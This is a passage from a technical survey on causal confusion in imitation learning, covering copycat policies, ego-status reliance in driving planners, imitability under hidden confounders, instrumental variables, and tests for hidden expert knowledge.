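Proxies can also come from the way engineers pool data, with no help from past actions. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, consider two robot datasets that share neither camera viewpoints nor tasks. Within each dataset viewpoint and task are independent, but in the pooled data the viewpoint narrows down the task. On a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (each determines the other), they calculate the association as

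$$\bar I=\frac{4}{C+4}$$

where C is the total variety of viewpoints and tasks within the two datasets, in bits. With one viewpoint and one task in each, C is 0 and the viewpoint gives the task away completely. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks in each, C is 8 and the association falls to a third.

### The first experiments

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea by adding the previous action to the inputs of standard control problems. They used MountainCar, in which a car has to get up a hill, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In MountainCar and Hopper they added the previous action as an extra number, and in the Atari games they drew a symbol for it on the screen. The comparison policies had the same design and learned from the same demonstrations, but random noise replaced the extra number, and the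 game screens had no symbol.

All the policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. The comparison policies approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew. The policies that could see the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, they scored worse despite having lower held-out error.

In these experiments, the researchers added the proxy deliberately. For a more natural case, de Haan and colleagues report driving figures from Wang and colleagues, who trained networks in the video game GTA V. The network that saw the car's past positions predicted the demonstrations better than the one that didn't, but drove only about half as far. It also needed more interventions (2.94 against 1.30) and had more collisions (6.49 against 3.38). This is weaker evidence about the cause, because a history of positions contains much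 more information than the previous action.

### Searching for the right subset of variables

De Haan and colleagues also proposed an algorithm for finding which variables a policy should use. If the observation consists of n variables, each of which may or may not be a cause of the expert's action, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes.

The first stage trains a single network to act on any of them. For each training example, the algorithm draws a random list G of n zeros and ones and multiplies the observation by it, which blanks out the variables marked zero. The network receives both the masked observation and the list:

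$$\pi_G(x)=f([x\odot G,\;G])$$

Afterwards, an engineer can choose any subset by setting G, without training again.

The demonstrations can't be used to identify the right subset, since subsets that include the brake light predict best. The second stage therefore gathers new evidence in one of two ways. In the first, the algorithm picks a subset, runs the policy for an episode and records the return. It then fits a linear regression that gives each variable a weight, and favours variables with high weights when it picks the next subset. In the second, the algorithm looks for states where policies with different subsets disagree most, such as a lit brake light on an empty road, and asks the expert what they would do there.

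Both versions identified the true causes in MountainCar and Hopper. The version using trial runs needed tens of episodes, whereas GAIL, another imitation method, needed about 1,500 on Hopper to do as well. The version using expert queries needed far fewer queries than DAgger, a standard method in which the expert labels the states that the learner reaches. DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. In Pong, the version using trial runs kept the ball and the paddles and discarded the symbol. Expert queries didn't work on the Atari games, perhaps because agreement with the expert predicts the score imperfectly.

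Training the network on different subsets of variables is more informative than blanking a variable in a finished policy, because the network has been trained to act without it. If the policy gets more reward when the brake light is removed from its input, the light was harming performance, whereas a drop in reward means the light was useful, at least alongside the other variables in the subset.

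The number of subsets limits the method. De Haan and colleagues compressed each screen into 30 numbers for Pong and Enduro, which gives about a billion subsets, and into 50 for UpNDown, which gives about 10¹⁵. Giving each variable one weight avoids trying every subset, but it assumes that a variable's contribution doesn't depend on which others are present. A proxy can violate this assumption, because it may help when the real cause is missing but hurt when it is present.

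The method also requires variables that are already separate. In an image, no subset of pixels corresponds to "the brake light, wherever it appears". When de Haan and colleagues rotated the three MountainCar inputs so that each number mixed all three variables, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. The activations of a large model mix far more variables. Trial runs in a real car would also be dangerous, because a policy using the wrong subset might not brake.

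### Copying the previous action

Wen, Lin and colleagues argued in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) that in many reported cases of causal confusion, the proxy is the expert's previous action. They call this the copycat problem. Their example is a car waiting at a red light. The expert brakes in every frame until the light turns green, then drives. A policy that repeats the previous action predicts the expert's action correctly in every frame except the one where the expert starts driving, but when it controls the car, it never starts moving.

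A learner is prone to copy the previous action when the expert's actions change slowly and the learner can work out the previous action from its input. Two successive camera images are enough to work it out, since they show how the car moved. Engineers have good reason to include past images, because a single image doesn't show how fast the car ahead is going.

To detect copying, Wen and colleagues measure how well past actions alone predict the next one. They train a small network to predict each action from the nine before it, once on the expert's trajectories and once on the policy's. Call the two prediction errors ε_expert and ε_policy. The action predictability ratio is

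$$\rho=\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{expert}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{policy}}}$$

A ratio above 1 means the policy's actions are more predictable from its past actions than the expert's are. Wen and colleagues report the logarithm of this ratio.

The ratio was above 1 in all six simulated robot tasks tested. It was about 3.3 for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and 38 for a humanoid. The learned policies tended to earn lower rewards relative to the expert on tasks with higher ratios. One walking robot fell because its right knee kept repeating the same movement when it should have bent, and some HalfCheetah policies never moved the robot from its starting position.

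A high ratio doesn't prove copying. A robot that has fallen over and lies still is very predictable, whatever made it fall. Human demonstrations also contain small random movements that a policy averages away, which raises the ratio. The measure is easy to apply because it needs only recorded actions, but it shows a pattern in the policy's behaviour without identifying the cause. Identifying the cause requires changing the history while keeping the current observation fixed.

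Deleting all information about the previous action isn't a solution either, because when actions change slowly, the previous action has a lot in common with the correct next one. Wen and colleagues therefore train the representation to discard only the information about the previous action that the next action doesn't share, which improved performance across their tasks.

Newer policies can have the opposite fault. A diffusion policy generates a movement by starting from random numbers and removing the noise in steps. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports the ratio for three simulated manipulation tasks, using only the previous action as the predictor. Older policies trained by regression had ratios above 1, as expected. The diffusion policies had ratios of roughly 0.01 to 0.1, although they received a long history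 of observations.

Some of this could come from random sampling, which makes successive actions less predictable even in a policy that attends to its past. But the results of a remedy called past-token prediction suggest that there was also a real gap. The remedy trains the policy to output the actions it has already taken along with the ones to come, so it can't discard the information about past actions. This brought the ratio close to the expert's and raised average success over six simulated tasks by more than 60% compared with the same policies without it. The gains were largest in tasks that require memory, such as returning a block to the place it came from.

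A policy can therefore fail by relying on its history too much or too little, and the current image alone isn't enough to tell which. In the block task, the original position is a decision-relevant variable that only the history contains.

### More data does not remove the problem

*Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) tested whether policies rely less on proxies when they have enough demonstrations. It used OCBench, a set of 28 simulated manipulation tasks. Scripted experts imitate features of human demonstrations by following narrow, smooth paths, varying their strategies, and occasionally making a mistake and recovering. The simulator produces up to 200,000 steps per second, so a policy can train continuously without seeing the same demonstration twice.

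Even with this stream, giving a policy the previous 24 states could reduce its success rate. The policies given this history had a lower training loss, and their actions were closer to the expert's. Overfitting can't explain the result, because there was no fixed dataset to overfit.

In another experiment, Park and Levine changed only the scale of the inputs. They standardised all of them, then multiplied the spatial coordinates by 0.1 or by 10. Every version contained the same information, and the training and validation errors were almost indistinguishable, but the success rates differed widely. On one task, they also compared each policy's actions with the scripted expert's in the states that the policy reached when run. The policy's error in those states tracked success better than its error on recorded data.

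This last measurement is practical wherever a scripted or human expert is available to query. It can show that two policies with the same held-out error behave differently once they are in control, but it doesn't identify which variable is responsible.

### Causal confusion or ordinary distribution shift

Park and Levine leave open why including history in a policy's input makes it perform worse. One possible reason is causal confusion, with the policy copying its last action. Another is that a policy with a larger input may encounter more inputs unlike its training data and behave unreliably on them, whichever features it uses.

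Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, had already argued for the second explanation. They point out that the supposed confounder in the experiments by de Haan and colleagues is the previous state and action, which the learner can observe. With no hidden common cause, p(A | X) equals p(A | do(X)), so cloning would find the right rule given unlimited data that covered every situation. They attribute the failures to limited data or a network too restricted to represent the expert. Small errors then take the policy into states the expert rarely visited, where it makes more errors. Over T steps, an error rate of ε can lead to as many as T²ε mistakes, compared with about Tε if the expert also labels the states the learner reaches and the expert can recover from single mistakes. With 1,000 steps and an error rate of 0.01%, that is up to 100 mistakes compared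 with about 0.1.

Some researchers accept that causal confusion is the right diagnosis when the expert acts on something the learner never sees. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) shows that correcting for distribution shift can't repair a policy in that case.

OCBench rules out only part of the explanation that Spencer and colleagues offer. Its endless stream of demonstrations provides unlimited data, but the expert keeps to narrow paths, so the data doesn't cover every situation. The worked example has the same gap. In the recordings, the light is off with a pedestrian present only in the single frame when the pedestrian arrives, but the policy is constantly in that situation.

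The two accounts overlap, since a proxy does harm only when the situation changes, but they make different predictions. A policy that copies its last action should err toward repeating it. If the history is changed to show a different last action, the policy should follow that action instead, even when every part of the input looks familiar. A policy that fails only because its input is unfamiliar should make mistakes of all kinds, and giving it a familiar history should help.

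Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) favour the coverage explanation in *BPP*. In one of their tasks, a robot enters a seven-digit password on buttons and has to remember how many it has pressed. They added a training objective that forced the network to represent this number. The network's accuracy improved on new expert demonstrations, but on the policy's own attempts it fell from 86% to 18%, and success at the task fell from 56% to 19%. So the network had learned to infer the count from features that were reliable only when an expert was pressing the buttons.

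Another of their results suggests that coverage isn't the only factor. Policies trained on the same demonstrations did much better when they learned to predict 50 future steps at once instead of 10, even when they carried out only 10 steps before predicting again. The error in reading the count grew 7.2 times between expert demonstrations and the policy's own attempts with 10-step predictions, and 2.9 times with 50-step predictions. Copying the last movement predicts the next moment well but the next 50 steps poorly, so the longer target makes that proxy less useful. The rescaling experiment in OCBench also suggests that coverage isn't the only factor, because success changed even though coverage and information were identical.

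The most direct evidence comes from interventions on the agent's history. *MOON* (2026) examines four policies that navigate simulated buildings by following spoken-style directions such as "go past the sofa and turn left". Once an agent had strayed more than two metres from the route, the researchers ran it twice from the same position, once with its visual history and once with only the current image. Clearing the history raised the success rate from 13.7% to 28.6% over 915 such states. When the agent was still on the route, clearing the history lowered the success rate from 76.0% to 48.3%, so the policies did need their history there.

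The mistakes had a direction. After a forward step that took the agent off the route, an expert at the same spot would have continued without turning in 1.9% of cases. The policies did so in 48.1% of cases, and in 10.9% once their history was gone. This is what copying predicts. The researchers then altered the history at least ten steps after the agent had left the route, and compared each version with clearing it:

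| History given to the policy | Success below that with a cleared history |
|---|---|
| Full history | 13.2 points |
| Same images, shuffled | 13.0 points |
| History from another scene | 12.5 points |
| Off-route images removed | 10.0 points |
| Copies of the current image | 8.7 points |
| Random noise | 7.7 points |

More than half of the harm remained when the history was pure noise, which contains no trace of the previous action. *MOON* suggests that the policies respond to the presence and length of a history more than to its content. That would also be a proxy, though not the one Wen and colleagues had in mind. But noise is also an unfamiliar input, so this result could equally reflect ordinary distribution shift. The history from another scene is more familiar and did nearly as much harm as the real one, but it too may show an agent walking forwards. A better test would keep the current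 view and swap in a normal history that ends in a turn. If the agent then turned, the previous action would be the cause.

On present evidence, neither explanation covers all the cases, and the two call for different repairs. If the policy follows one proxy, removing that proxy or breaking its correlation in the data should be enough. If unfamiliar histories are the problem, the policy needs demonstrations of recovery or a shorter input. Sobol Mark and colleagues shortened the input by using a vision-language model to pick out a few important moments, such as each button press, and showing the policy only those. Success on four real-world tasks was 70% higher than with the best alternative.

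### Driving models that plan from their own speed

Self-driving research offers a clear case of a proxy that went unnoticed because of the benchmark. Many planners take as input both camera images and the car's own speed, acceleration and heading, known as the ego status. For years researchers compared these planners on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, by the distance between the planned path and the human driver's. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained Ego-MLP, a small network with no camera input, and altered the inputs of VAD, a leading camera-based planner.

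| Planner | Average distance from the human path over 3 seconds |
|---|---|
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 m |
| VAD | 0.37 m |
| VAD with blank camera images | 0.46 m |
| Going straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m |
| VAD trained without ego status | 1.25 m |
| VAD told half its true speed | 3.19 m |

The first row shows that, on this benchmark, cameras add almost nothing for a planner that already knows the car's motion. The car is going straight in 73.9% of the data, so carrying on as before is usually right. In the row with blank images, the VAD network's object detection failed completely, but its plan hardly changed.

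The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because any good planner should produce a different path at half the speed, when the car can't cover the same distance. Sensitivity to speed is a fault only if the planner also fails to respond to the road. With blank images, VAD's planned paths crossed the kerb in 3.71% of cases instead of 2.47%, a larger relative change than the change in average distance. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) concludes from these results that a low open-loop error is weak evidence that a planner reasons over the scene.

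Closed-loop benchmarks have since made the difference visible. Bench2Drive puts planners on 220 simulated routes with merging traffic, obstacles and emergency stops. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, report results for earlier planners and for their own, PGS:

| Planner | Open-loop error | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| AD-MLP (ego status and past path only) | 3.64 m | 0% |
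| VAD | 0.91 m | 15.0% |
| UniAD | 0.73 m | 16.4% |
| DriveTransformer | 0.62 m | 35.0% |
| PGS | 0.77 m | 48.6% |

AD-MLP, the predecessor of Ego-MLP, fails every route. It also has by far the worst open-loop error, so even testing on recordings can reveal the failure of a planner without cameras if the drives are varied enough. Among planners with cameras, open-loop error is a poor predictor of driving success. Huang and colleagues also trained a version of PGS without imitation, using only the lanes and other vehicles that its perception system detected. Its open-loop error was 2.89 m, compared with 0.87 m for an imitation-only version, but it succeeded in 33.4% of merging and overtaking scenarios, compared with 14.9% for the imitation-only version.

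Huang and colleagues credit the improvement to less causal confusion, which they attribute to noise in human driving. The scores don't establish this, because the training also explicitly penalizes collisions with other vehicles, which would help a planner whether or not it relied on proxies. A more specific test holds the history fixed and varies something that should change the plan. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, built such a benchmark from recordings by Waymo, the robotaxi company. Each scenario pairs the same one-second history with several destinations, so a planner that only extends its past path can't reach them all.

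The dependence on speed persists in the newest kind of driving model. Alpamayo-1.5 takes in camera images, writes out its reasoning and then plans a path. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) removed or replaced one input at a time in 120 recorded clips. Removing the history of the car's motion changed the planned forward movement about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did, and swapping the written reasoning for another changed it least. In clips chosen for unusual events such as roadworks and dense crowds, the ratio between motion history and cameras was about twelve. The cameras mattered much more for steering.

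A plan has to depend on speed, so Cercola and colleagues also tested how the model responded to something that should have overridden speed. They made the car in front stop in a closed-loop simulation built from real drives. In the 24 scenes where the model had to brake to avoid a collision, it slowed by about 2 metres per second compared with its normal driving, but still hit the stopped car in 13. It never hit the car in front when that car kept moving.

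## When the expert saw something the learner could not

Alpamayo-1.5 hit stopped cars that were visible in its camera images. In a car without a microphone, however, the sound of a horn never enters the network. Evidence of such a gap has to come from outside the network, either from knowing what the expert could perceive or from the expert's decisions.

A missing sensor doesn't always matter. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2021) describes a human driver who reacts to horns and a learner that has only camera recordings. In a deliberately simple version, the positions in front, behind and to the side each have a 0.5 probability of containing a car. The horn sounds when the number of cars is odd, and the right action depends only on the horn. A learner with all three views can count the cars and earn the driver's full reward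 of 1 without hearing the horn. If it has no side camera, the count is equally likely to be odd or even whatever the other views show, so every policy earns 0.5.

### Imitability

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) shows when a learner can match an expert's performance from what the learner sees. The expert's performance is imitable if the demonstrations determine a policy that produces the same distribution of rewards as the expert in every model of the world that fits a given causal graph. The learner never sees the rewards, and it doesn't have to choose the same action as the expert in each case.

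The expert's performance is imitable if and only if the learner can observe a set of variables Z that, when held fixed, makes the action and the reward independent in the graph with all arrows leaving the action removed. In other words, once Z is known, the only link between the expert's action and the reward is the action's own effect. The learner can then copy how often the expert took each action for each value of Z.

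Zhang and colleagues illustrate a failure with drone footage of a motorway. The footage shows the positions and speeds of the cars, Z, and the acceleration X that a driver chose. The driver also watched the tail light L of the car in front, which is invisible from above. The light affects both the driver's choice and the reward Y:

$$X\leftarrow L\rightarrow Y$$

This path stays open whatever the learner does with Z, so the criterion fails. In the numerical version, someone who knows only Z has a 50% chance of guessing L, and each combination of Z and L has one correct action. The driver always picks it and earns 1. For each Z, the driver takes each action half the time in the recordings, and a clone that chooses at random in the same proportions earns 0.5. Recording the rewards wouldn't help the clone choose between the actions, because both always succeeded when the driver took them.

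Now remove the arrow from L to Y, so that the driver reacts to the light but the reward depends only on Z and the acceleration. The criterion holds with Z alone, and cloning works:

$$P(y\mid do(\pi))=\sum_{z,x}P(z)\,P(x\mid z)\,P(y\mid x,z)=P(y)$$

The clone will often accelerate when this driver would have braked, but it gets the same rewards overall. The horn, by contrast, matters to the decision, but the three camera views already contain all the information it would give the learner.

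A learner can know the average effect of every action and still be unable to match the expert. Zhang and colleagues give a graph in which the learner can calculate those effects exactly from the data. But the expert acts on a coin flip that the learner can't see and earns a reward of 1, while every policy available to the learner earns 0.5.

Failing the criterion shows only that imitation can go wrong, because the criterion covers every model with the same causal graph. The actual loss may be small if the hidden variable has only a weak effect. The criterion also takes the graph as given, so somebody has to think of the tail light before the criterion can show that its absence matters.

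### Sequences of actions

When an expert takes several actions in a row, checking each one separately can give the wrong answer. Kumor and colleagues show this with two hidden coin flips, U₁ and U₂. The expert sees U₁ and copies it as the first action. Everyone then sees whether the two coins differ, and the expert copies that as the second action. The reward is 1 if the two actions together correctly indicate U₂, so the expert always earns it.

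In the recordings, the expert's first action reveals U₁, so anyone who also knows whether the coins differ can work out U₂. An older criterion that checks each action separately, with the expert's earlier actions held fixed, therefore finds no problem. But when the learner acts, its first action is a guess that contains no information about U₁, and the learner earns 0.5.

Kumor and colleagues correct this by working backwards from the last action. After checking each action, they replace the expert's rule for it with the learner's and check the action before it in the altered graph. They prove that the learner can match the expert if and only if every action passes. An action passes if the learner sees enough to imitate it, or if the learner's later actions make it irrelevant to the reward. A learner can therefore get an early action wrong and still match the expert.

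The number of variables to check grows with the length of the task. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* handles tasks of a thousand steps or more by assuming that hidden influences reach only a few steps back and applying the criterion within a short sliding window. In its main experiment, a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze in the wind. The expert knows which way the robot faces, but the learner has only a compass that the wind disturbs. The criterion excludes the compass. When the researchers changed the wind, all four standard methods that used the compass fell to 0% success. The best method that did not use the compass reached 90.7% in a medium maze and 58.9% in a large one, slightly above the expert's 87.6% and 55.9%.

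The robot's true orientation was still missing, so exact imitation wasn't guaranteed, but position, joint angles and speeds were enough to get through the maze. The methods with and without the compass earned similar returns as long as the wind stayed as it had been in the demonstrations, so ordinary evaluation would not have revealed the fault. The researchers knew to leave out the compass only because they had built the simulator and had its causal graph.

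### Past states as instruments

A hidden influence can also distort the recorded actions without the expert knowing. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (2022) uses wind as its example. When a pilot flies a quadcopter in a steady wind, the recorded heading is the pilot's intended heading plus the push of the wind. The wind has also already moved the aircraft, so the aircraft's position is correlated with the error in the heading. A clone therefore learns to reproduce the error.

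Suppose a pilot always tries to steer back towards a line by exactly the aircraft's distance from it, s. The aircraft was a distance z from the line before the current wind, which then added u, so s = z + u. If the wind also adds u to the recorded correction, the recorded value is −s + u = −z. When z and u are independent and have equal variance, the best straight-line fit of the recorded correction to s has a slope of −½, so a clone that learns this fit steers back half as hard as the pilot intended.

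The remedy is an instrument, a variable that influences the state, is unrelated to the noise, and affects the action only through the state. The old position z qualifies. Each extra metre of z adds a metre to s and lowers the recorded correction by 1. Dividing the change in the correction by the change in s gives the pilot's true rule, −1.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) combines this noise with a variable that only the expert sees. In its example, an airline's experts set fares knowing about seasonal demand, which the dataset omits. Operating costs also affect the recorded fares, but the experts don't know them when they choose a profit margin. The learner should try to infer the demand without imitating the effect of the costs.

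If the noise at one time is unrelated to the noise k steps earlier, the history up to that earlier point, h₍ₜ₋ₖ₎, can serve as the instrument. The method looks for a policy π whose errors average zero given that older history:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[a_t-\pi(h_t)\mid h_{t-k}\big]=0$$

The policy itself uses the history hₜ, because past fares and sales contain traces of demand. Shao and colleagues prove that over T steps its return falls short of the expert's by at most

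$$T^2\,(c\,\varepsilon\,\nu+2\delta)$$

Here ε is the error in fitting the equation, ν is larger when the instrument is weaker, and c measures how much the noise disturbs the outcome. The last term, δ, measures how much about the variable that only the expert saw cannot be inferred from the history. More demonstrations can reduce ε but not δ.

In the simulated airline, plain cloning did little better than random actions, and adding the history to its input hardly helped. An instrument-based method without history did better, and a method that used both instruments and history did best. The combined method lost its lead when the noise lasted 20 steps, because a history that old contains little about present demand. Instruments therefore remove the noise, but they recover the expert's private information only to the extent that the history reflects it.

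The method depends on choosing an instrument old enough to be unaffected by the noise. In *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025) let each disturbance affect three consecutive actions instead of two, and earlier methods performed much worse. They propose checking each past state by fitting a rule with that state as the instrument, then testing whether the remaining errors are independent of the state. Under their assumptions, the check finds the valid states given enough data. But if all the relationships are linear and the noise is normally distributed, every past state passes, valid or not. Shao and colleagues also assume that the noise is added to the action, and warn that this is often untrue in healthcare.

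### Testing whether the expert knows more

All these methods start from an idea of what might be hidden. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, offer a test that doesn't require one. It asks whether the expert's decision D still helps to predict the outcome Y once everything the learner sees, X, is held fixed. The hypothesis to reject is that it doesn't:

$$Y\perp D\mid X$$

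The procedure pairs cases with the same or nearly the same X. Within each pair, it swaps the expert's two decisions with probability one half, then counts how many decisions match the outcomes across the whole dataset. It repeats this many times. If the real decisions match the outcomes better than almost all of the swapped versions, the expert distinguished between cases that look identical to the learner.

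Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score based on nine facts such as pulse and haemoglobin, served as the learner. An adverse outcome meant urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or readmission within 30 days of being sent home.

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with an adverse outcome who were admitted | Other patients sent home |
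|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The physicians knew something beyond the nine facts, even though the score looks like the better decision-maker on accuracy alone. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine facts, swapping the physicians' decisions within each pair would have added an error in 42 pairs and removed one in only 2 (p < 0.001). If the physicians had known only those facts, the split should have been about even. No algorithm that uses only the nine facts could reproduce what the physicians knew, however well it was trained. The test doesn't identify the extra information, though the researchers mention blood thinners, which the score leaves out and a physician can ask about.

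The meaning of a positive result for a learned policy depends on X, the information the evaluator holds fixed. If X is the policy's entire input, the expert must have used information the policy did not observe. Alur and colleagues note that X can also be an algorithm's prediction. A positive result then shows that the prediction lacks information the expert had, but the algorithm may have received that information and lost it. Using the prediction as X is easier for a driving policy, because camera images almost never match and the procedure works poorly when X has many dimensions. Poor matches can also produce false positives, since the expert may be responding to a visible difference between the two cases.

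A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because the expert may have missed the variable too, or there may be too few matched pairs in which the expert decided differently.

The test can also fail when the expert's action changes the outcome. Suppose a driver hears a horn, brakes and avoids a crash. On another day the camera images are identical but there is no horn, and the driver carries on safely. Neither drive ends in a crash, so swapping the two decisions doesn't reveal that the driver needed to hear the horn. In the hospital example, the opposite error would occur if admission led to treatment that counted as an adverse outcome, because admissions would then seem well informed even if they weren't. Alur and colleagues reduce this risk by using a hospital system where a specialist, not the emergency physician, usually decides on treatment. For driving, a better outcome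 would be one that braking can't change, such as whether a car was in the blind spot.

### Information that changes the prediction but not the action

Even a correct positive result doesn't show that the learner lacks a decision-relevant variable. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, point out that an expert can improve a prediction without changing the best action. Given the losses in the pedestrian example, the car should brake whenever the chance of a pedestrian is above 1%. If the chance is 20% based on the cameras, and a passenger's remark would move it to either 5% or 60%, the remark improves the prediction, but the car should brake either way.

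They measure what the expert's signal h adds as the regret from keeping the action aₓ that was best without it:

$$\mathrm{VoI}=\mathbb{E}_h\Big[\max_a\mathbb{E}[G\mid a,x,h]-\mathbb{E}[G\mid a_x,x,h]\Big]$$

This is the value of information in another form.

Shah and colleagues compared a chest X-ray classifier with five radiologists on five conditions, which gave 25 combinations. When false alarms and missed conditions were weighted equally, the radiologists' readings that improved the prediction more also tended to be worth more to the decision in all 25. The researchers then weighted a false alarm five times as heavily as a missed condition, while the classifier and the radiologists' knowledge stayed the same. In 18 of the 25 combinations, the radiologist's reading now had no estimated value. Of the cases where classifier and radiologist disagreed most, 97.4% would have led to the same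 action anyway. An evaluator who finds hidden expertise therefore has to specify how much each kind of error matters before calling it a gap.

### Testing whether a decision-maker neglects the record

The reverse question is whether a decision-maker ignores recorded information. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) studies New York City judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial, officially based on whether they will return to court. A judge who departs from a statistical prediction may be making a mistake, but may also have noticed something in the courtroom, or may weigh releasing someone who doesn't return against detaining someone who would have returned differently. The paper tests for decisions that neither the judge's extra information nor the judge's weighing of these errors can explain.

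Suppose a judge releases some defendants from a high-risk group, and 40% of them fail to appear. The same judge detains some defendants from a low-risk group, of whom at most 25% would have failed to appear. Private information can't justify this, because even the people the judge singled out for detention were safer on average than those released. Any judge who wants to avoid failures to appear would do better by releasing more of the second group and fewer of the first. In general, a judge passes only if

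$$\max_{x_1}\mu_1(x_0,x_1)\le\min_{x_1}\bar\mu_0(x_0,x_1)$$

where μ₁ is the failure rate among the released and μ̄₀ is the highest possible rate among the detained. The comparison holds x₀ fixed, the characteristics that may affect how the judge weighs errors, and varies x₁, which should affect only the judge's estimate of risk.

The test assumes that some recorded characteristics don't affect the judge's preferences, and that there is a limit on how often detained defendants would have failed to appear. Rambachan proves that without the first assumption, preferences that vary freely can usually explain any pattern of decisions, and that without the second, perfect private information can always explain it. He gets the limit from the nearly random assignment of cases to judges, since lenient judges release people whom stricter ones would detain.

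He tested the 25 judges with the most cases, who had heard 243,118 between them. After correction for multiple tests, between 20% and 32% of the judges failed, depending on whether the test allowed their preferences to vary with the defendant's race, age or type of charge. The decisions of those who failed implied estimates of risk that differed too little between the safest and riskiest defendants. These percentages are lower bounds, because a judge can neglect a fact without producing a reversal large enough to detect.

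If either assumption is wrong, the test can wrongly indicate that a judge misjudged defendants' risk. For example, a judge might fail it because of a reluctance to detain parents of small children. The random assignment passed Rambachan's checks in every group except young black defendants. Because he grouped defendants by predicted risk, a failure shows that a judge underused the record, but not which fact the judge neglected. For a learned policy, it is more direct to change one fact in the input and rerun the policy. Rambachan's test is more useful when an evaluator has only a log of past decisions and their outcomes.

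## What performance across many tasks reveals about internal distinctions

A log of past decisions covers only the questions that came up. An evaluator can also give a learned policy new tasks, and can sometimes infer from the scores alone that the policy distinguishes two situations. If the situations call for different actions, a policy that doesn't distinguish them will behave the same way in both and do badly in at least one. A policy that does well in both must therefore distinguish them. Several recent theorems make this argument exact in terms of regret, the shortfall from the best achievable performance as a fraction of the best.

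### Regret on a single bet

In *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026), each task is a bet on what the agent would observe after a fixed sequence of actions. For a car in a simulator, the bet could be on whether driving on for two seconds leads to a collision. The agent bets yes or no, the simulator carries out the actions, and the agent wins if it was right. The bet doesn't affect what happens in the simulator.

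Suppose the right bet wins with probability ½ + m, where m is the margin, and the wrong bet wins with probability ½ − m. An agent that places the wrong bet with probability w then wins with probability

$$V=(1-w)\left(\tfrac12+m\right)+w\left(\tfrac12-m\right)=\tfrac12+m-2mw$$

The best possible agent wins with probability ½ + m, so the regret is

$$1-\frac{V}{\tfrac12+m}=w\cdot\frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

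With a margin of 0.4, the right bet wins 90% of the time and the factor multiplying w is 0.889, so an agent that bets wrongly a quarter of the time has a regret of 0.222. With a margin of 0.01, the factor is only 0.039, so even an agent that always bets wrongly has low regret. Regret is therefore informative about the agent only when one outcome is clearly more likely than the other.

### Ruling out a merged pair

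Now take two frames that differ only in whether a pedestrian is in the road. With the pedestrian there, driving on leads to a collision with probability 0.9. On the clear road the probability is 0.1. If the agent's representation merges the two frames, the agent bets yes with the same probability q in both. Its chance of error is 1 − q with the pedestrian and q without. These sum to 1 whatever q is, so the average regret on the pair is

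$$\tfrac12\big[(1-q)+q\big]\times0.889=0.444$$

An agent that always bets yes has a regret of 0 with the pedestrian and 0.889 without, and an agent that tosses a coin has a regret of 0.444 in both frames. Both agents average about 0.444, and larger margins raise that average. If an agent's average regret on the pair is below 0.444, its representation doesn't merge the two frames.

The proof assumes that the bet depends on the frame only through the representation, so it can't show that a particular layer of a network contains the distinction if other connections carry information around that layer. The frames must also differ only in the pedestrian, or an agent could win both bets using a proxy such as crossing markings.

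Most evaluations average over many pairs and many bets, which weakens the bound. If only a tenth of the combinations involve a merged pair with opposite bets at this margin, the guaranteed regret falls to 0.044. An average regret of 0.05 means at most 11% of combinations are of this kind. Regret on a pair as rare as a pedestrian in 0.1% of frames therefore has to be measured separately.

A car that bets correctly on collisions may still fail to brake, because betting and driving are different tasks. The evaluator can apply the same reasoning to driving. Suppose the better of two actions succeeds with probability u and the worse with probability v. If the policy chooses the worse action with probability w, its regret is w(u − v)/u. If a policy treats two situations as the same when their best actions are opposite, its average regret across them is at least half the smaller of the two values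 of (u − v)/u.

### Bets at other odds

An even-odds bet tests only whether the agent can tell if a probability is above or below 50%, which isn't enough for driving. With the costs used earlier, a car should brake whenever the chance of a pedestrian is above 1%. Suppose the chance is 20% on one street and 0.1% on another. Betting against a pedestrian is right on both, so an agent could represent the two streets identically and still bet perfectly, although the car should brake only on the first. Nayebi proves that perfect answers to all even-odds bets don't, in general, determine the probabilities.

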